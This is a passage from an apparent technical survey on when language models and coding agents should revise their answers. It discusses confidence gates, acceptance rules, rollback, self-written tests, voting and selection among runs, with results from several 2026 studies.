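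A gate would help most if it allowed revision of every wrong answer and no correct ones. It would then cause no harm and raise accuracy by $(1-a_0)r$, where $a_0$ is the baseline accuracy and $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the 122 helpful flips in Zhang's records put this limit at 3.7 points above the accuracy of the first answers. Zhang's gate gained 1.4 points. Getting closer to the limit requires better information about which answers are wrong, which changing the threshold cannot provide.

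Lee found a larger shortfall in a related experiment. He again altered models' internal activity to make them keep an answer under pushback, but this time only when a predictor judged the answer to be right. The predictor had a respectable AUROC of 0.81, yet the best gain was 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With the answer key in place of the predictor, the gains were 6.9 and 1.5 points. The predictor wasn't accurate enough to capture most of the possible gain for the smaller model.

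### Thresholds that stop working

The right threshold depends on the recovery and harm rates, so a threshold can become wrong even if the confidence signal stays accurate. If a new critic raises the harm rate from 5 to 20 percent while recovery stays at 40 percent, the threshold should rise from 11 to 33 percent. A gate that keeps the old threshold will revise many answers it should leave alone. Measuring these rates requires tasks with known answers, as in the 50-task pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend for critics.

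A new mix of tasks causes the same difficulty. Reitich's estimated rates became less accurate when the mix changed. Reitich also tried a gate that applies an operation to a group of questions only when the estimated repairs outnumber the estimated losses. On GSM8K, the predicted direction of change matched the observed direction in all four groups. But the predictions and the check used the same questions, so the match doesn't show that the rule would work on new ones.

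Training can also change the first answers on which a gate relies. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) examines this for models that answer questions about videos and can look at more frames before revising. If training rewards only the final answer, a right first answer leads to the reward with probability $1-h$ and a wrong one with probability $r$. Being right at the start is therefore worth only

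$$(1-h) - r = 1-r-h$$

If revision fixes 40 percent of wrong first answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones, getting the first answer right raises the expected reward by 0.55 of the reward for a right final answer. This gain shrinks as the model gets better at fixing its errors. Rewarding improvement is worse, because a mistake that the model later fixes gets a higher reward than an answer that was right throughout. The model's first answers can then get worse, and its reported confidence does not show the decline.

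## Choosing between the old version and the new one

An acceptance rule applies after the revision exists, unlike a gate. The system saves the original, generates the revision, and replaces the original only if there is evidence that the revision is better. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the system keeps the original.

Let $u$ be the share of helpful flips that the rule accepts and $v$ the share of harmful ones. The change in accuracy is then

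$$(1-a_0)\,r\,u - a_0\,h\,v$$

Suppose an agent answers 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and revising every answer repairs 40 and ruins 45. A rule that accepts 90 percent of the repairs and 10 percent of the harmful revisions turns the net loss of 5 correct answers into a net gain of about 31. Even a much worse rule would help, as long as it is more than 1.125 times as likely to accept a repair as a harmful revision.

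The drawback is that an acceptance rule needs all 1,000 revisions and a check on each, whereas the gate in the earlier example revised only 200 answers. Using both makes sense. If the gate picks the same 200 answers and the acceptance rule checks the revisions, the gain is about 27, with a fifth as many revisions.

### A saved program survives a bad edit

Suppose a coding agent writes a function to calculate library fines, which have a higher daily rate after the first week. The draft passes the project's two tests, so the system saves it. A reviewer then claims that once a book is more than a week late, the higher rate applies to every late day, including the first seven, and the agent rewrites the function.

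| Test | Saved draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days late, $0.60 | $0.60, passes | $0.60, passes |
| 10 days late, $2.90 | $2.90, passes | $5.00, fails |

The rewrite fails a test that the draft passed, so the system discards it and restores the draft.

If the project had only the three-day test, both versions would pass, and the system would keep the draft only because it favors the original in a tie. The same default would reject a rewrite that fixed a real bug the tests didn't cover. A wrong test is worse, because if the agent had misread the rule and written the ten-day test itself, the test would require $5.00 and the system would replace the right program with the wrong one.

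### Running the original and the proposed fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen tried this kind of comparison to reduce false rejections. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected one, their filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original | Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approve the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
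| Passes | Fails | Approve the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Uphold the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the reviewer judge again, up to twice |

The filter greatly reduced false rejections. These are averages over the five reviewers.

| Task set | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 → 16.3% | 3.7 → 4.6% |
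| MBPP | 69.0 → 28.9% | 4.4 → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 → 24.0% | 14.5 → 16.5% |

Some faulty programs got through because they passed the tests. Jin and Chen saw this most on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

The filter still rejected some correct programs, which is more surprising because they pass the benchmark's own tests. Most of these rejections probably happened because GPT-4o wrote faulty extra tests or because reviewers didn't supply a usable fix.

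The benchmark's tests are close to an answer key, so the results show how well the filter works with very good evidence. An agent in a real project has to rely on existing tests or write new ones.

### Finding the tests that an edit might break

A large project can have thousands of tests, so running them all after every edit is slow. But running only the tests near the edited file misses code elsewhere that depends on it. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that reads a Python project and links each source file to the tests that exercise it, directly or through other functions. The agent gets these links as a text file, looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and fixes any failures before submitting.

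The evaluation used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. One comparison group had no extra help, and another had instructions to write tests first but no map.

| | No help | "Write tests first" | Test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

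Two tasks account for almost all of the 70 percent fall in the rate of broken tests that Alonso and colleagues emphasize, and the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. In one task, the agent without help broke all 322 existing tests, while the agent with the map broke 12. In the other, the agent without help broke all 80, and the agent with the map submitted nothing. These two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. The increase under "write tests first" is also concentrated, with four tasks accounting for 683 of the 799 failures. The map may well prevent failures this large, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

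None of the patches in this experiment both solved its task and broke an existing test. An acceptance rule that discarded every patch with a regression would therefore have thrown away about a third of the patches and lost no solved task. (SWE-bench normally counts a task as solved only if the existing tests still pass. If Alonso and colleagues used that definition, this result is automatic.)

They also used a true acceptance rule to improve the tool itself. In each round, the system saved the files and had an agent make one change. If the unit tests failed, it restored the files. Otherwise it ran the tool on ten benchmark tasks, kept the change if the score rose or stayed level, and restored the best earlier version if the score fell. It kept 4 of the 15 changes.

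The reported gain, from 12 to 60 percent of tasks solved, is hard to trust. A score of 12 percent isn't possible on ten tasks, so the starting figure probably comes from a different set. Comparing many versions on the same ten tasks also favours changes that scored well by luck.

### Tests that an agent writes itself

A project's existing tests can show that an edit broke something, but they usually can't show that it fixed the reported bug. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, had one agent write a test for the bug while another repaired it. (This is a different group from the one that compared revision by people and models.)

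The test-writing agent sees the bug report and the faulty code but not the repair. Its test must run properly and fail on the faulty code, since a test that passes on that code can't detect the bug. The system then freezes the test so the repair agent can't weaken it to make its patch pass. The system submits the first patch if it passes. Otherwise, the repair agent sees the test output and can revise the patch up to five times.

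This worked well on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The first patch was supposed to reject a setting of the wrong type, but it skipped the check when the setting was an empty list. The test caught this, and the agent corrected one condition.

Across the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the results depended heavily on who wrote the tests. In the table, a valid test fails on the faulty code and passes once the developers' own fix is applied. The repair agent was a Qwen model, either as released or further trained on repairs.

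| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved, original repair agent | Tasks solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with the untrained Qwen model's tests than with no tests. The original agent's score fell by 3.9 points, or about 20 tasks. Bad tests can cause agents to rewrite correct patches needlessly, as the tests in *Reflexion* did.

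If the test-writing agent can't produce a usable test in five attempts, the system keeps the first patch. But if there is a test and no revision passes it, the system submits the latest patch. So when no correct patch can pass the test, the system will revise a correct first patch five times and then discard it, unless the repair agent decides to ignore the test. Going back to the first patch would prevent this loss, but it would also discard any later patch that fixed the bug but failed the bad test. Tao and colleagues didn't compare the two policies.

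Even a valid test can cover too little. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the repairs, its score rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's own tests would have raised the Pro score to 73.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro tasks require several behaviours to change, while each generated test focuses on one.

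### Checking correctness with something other than the loop's own tool

A loop can also use a static analyzer, a program that inspects code for style problems or security flaws without running it. Revisions can remove every warning and still break the program, so the study has to check separately that it works, using tests that didn't guide the revision.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Among the results that showed a gain in the intended quality, nearly three in ten didn't report what happened to correctness. In about another quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. These shares cover all techniques, including prompting and training, so they aren't specific to loops driven by tools. Kadam found that loops with analyzers preserved correctness mainly when they also required each revision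 to pass tests.

Testing revisions before accepting them can fail too. Kadam reran ten techniques on four models. One was an analyzer loop that accepted revisions only if they passed public tests. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the loop lowered correctness by up to 9.94 points on the two models that were most accurate initially. The bad revisions passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

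The size of the loss may be specific to that benchmark. Models have probably seen its problems in training and already solve nearly all of them, so revision can break many correct answers but fix only a few wrong ones. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than chance would explain.

### Voting over several revised answers

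Many tasks have no tests to run. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on agreement among answers. The model writes eight separate solutions to a math problem, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and returns the most common final answer.

A majority vote can correct mistakes that revision introduces in only a few solutions. Suppose all eight solutions start out right and revision has a 10 percent chance of spoiling each one, independently of the others. The chance that it spoils four or more is about 0.5 percent, so the right answer nearly always keeps its majority. But if the solutions go wrong only when the model makes the same misreading in all eight, the chance of losing the right answer is still 10 percent.

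The solutions are likely to share some errors because they resemble one another. When Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to AIME problems by similarity, two solutions formed about 1.2 groups on average, and 32 formed only about 2.5.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting over revised answers beat voting over eight unrevised ones for all four models.

| Model | Vote over first answers | Vote over revised answers |
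|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 56.2% |

The comparison favours revision because both methods produce eight solutions per problem, but revision uses far more computing. Each revised solution takes 13 calls to the model, so revision makes 104 calls per problem, while the simple vote makes 8. The critiques also added little to the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6 percent without them, so nearly all of its improvement came from rewriting the solution several times.

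### Rolling back on the model's own score

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) keeps earlier answers and gives each version an error score from 0 to 1. The score is based on how far five fresh solutions disagree, the model's reported uncertainty about its weakest step, and whether each step follows from the last. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version. If revisions alternate between two answers, it picks the version with the lowest score.

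The full system reached 79.8 percent accuracy on 440 reasoning tasks, most built around a planted error. Without rollback, it reached 77.1 percent, solving about 12 fewer tasks.

Rollback also cut overshoot, which Wu and colleagues describe as damage done by correction, from 15.6 to 8.2 percent of tasks. But they count overshoot whenever the error score jumps, whether or not the answer got worse, so these figures aren't rates of harm. If a revision replaced a right answer with a wrong one that sounded more certain, the score would fall, and the system would accept the revision and record no overshoot.

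Part of the score also has little to do with the version being judged, because it measures how consistently the model answers the question across the five fresh solutions, not whether they match the current answer. If all five agree before a revision and only three agree afterwards, the score rises by 0.16, which is enough to trigger a rollback even if the revision was good.

Asking a model directly which version is better has the same weakness, because the model may choose the wrong one. The optional third prompt in the If-or-Else experiments used this method and brought small gains, but Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. A judge that inaccurate would accept harmful revisions almost as often as helpful ones.

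### Challenging the criticism before anyone edits

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tried to keep bad criticism from causing bad revisions. A reviewer reads the code and lists its faults, and a critic then challenges the review. They exchange comments for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. The main agent edits the code only after they agree, and if they immediately agree that there are no faults, it leaves the code alone.

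Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the solver, the reviewer and the critic. It solved 77 percent of 105 programming-contest problems both alone and with a reviewer, and 87 percent with a reviewer and a critic. On SWE-bench Verified, the full procedure raised the score from 71.6 to 75.2 percent, a net gain of 18 tasks, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Agreement between two copies of a model isn't strong evidence, though. Qiu and Gill also compared the procedure's reviews of 100 real code changes with human reviewers' comments. The procedure's F1 score (a combined measure of how many of its comments matched the human ones and how many human comments it missed) was 0.457, lower than a single reviewer's 0.495. In one case, the reviewer approved faulty code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed the objection without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final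 review didn't mention the bug.

Qiu and Gill changed the instructions to make the critic say whether it was citing code or only raising a concern. The reviewer then had to cite code to settle each concern. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They found the problem and tested the solution on the same 100 changes, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

The procedure also spoiled at least one good repair. Asked to add an option to a function that writes tables, the agent working alone made a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. With the procedure on, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent added a reading function, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. The discussion took place while the agent was still planning,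 so there was no earlier patch to restore. An acceptance rule could have helped only if the agent had written and saved a simple version first.

### Choosing among finished runs

A critic that interrupts an agent changes the rest of the run. An alternative is to let the agent finish several runs without interruption and keep the best one. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this when interruptions disrupt an agent more often than they rescue it. They estimate that even a critic with no false alarms would improve results less than always choosing the better of two runs.

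A real choice won't be perfect. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$. If exactly one of two runs succeeds, suppose the system picks it with probability $c$. The chance of ending up with a success is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)c$, so the gain over a single run is

$$p(1-p)(2c-1)$$

If the system picks at random, $c$ is 0.5 and the second run is wasted. For Qwen on HotpotQA, always choosing correctly would have gained 11 points. Choosing correctly 75 percent of the time would have gained half as much, and 53 percent would have gained less than one point.

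Kadam compared selection with revision, allowing each method the same number of model calls (4, 8 or 16). Generating several programs and picking one with a ranking formula matched or beat self-refinement and a reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the formula didn't use. Kadam then tested 66 published techniques against this kind of selection. Only one did clearly better at its own main goal, which is about as many as chance would produce.

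Selection can do harm if it uses the wrong evidence. On two models, a selection formula that gave weight to analyzer warnings chose programs that failed more hidden tests as the number of candidates grew. A larger pool was more likely to include a program that had few warnings but didn't work.

Selection and rollback work only when discarding a version also removes its effects, so they fail for actions that can't be undone. For example, two finished runs of an agent that pays invoices would pay the same invoice twice. To prevent this, the system would have to compare the proposed payments before sending either one, or run the agent on a copy of the accounts that isn't connected to the bank.
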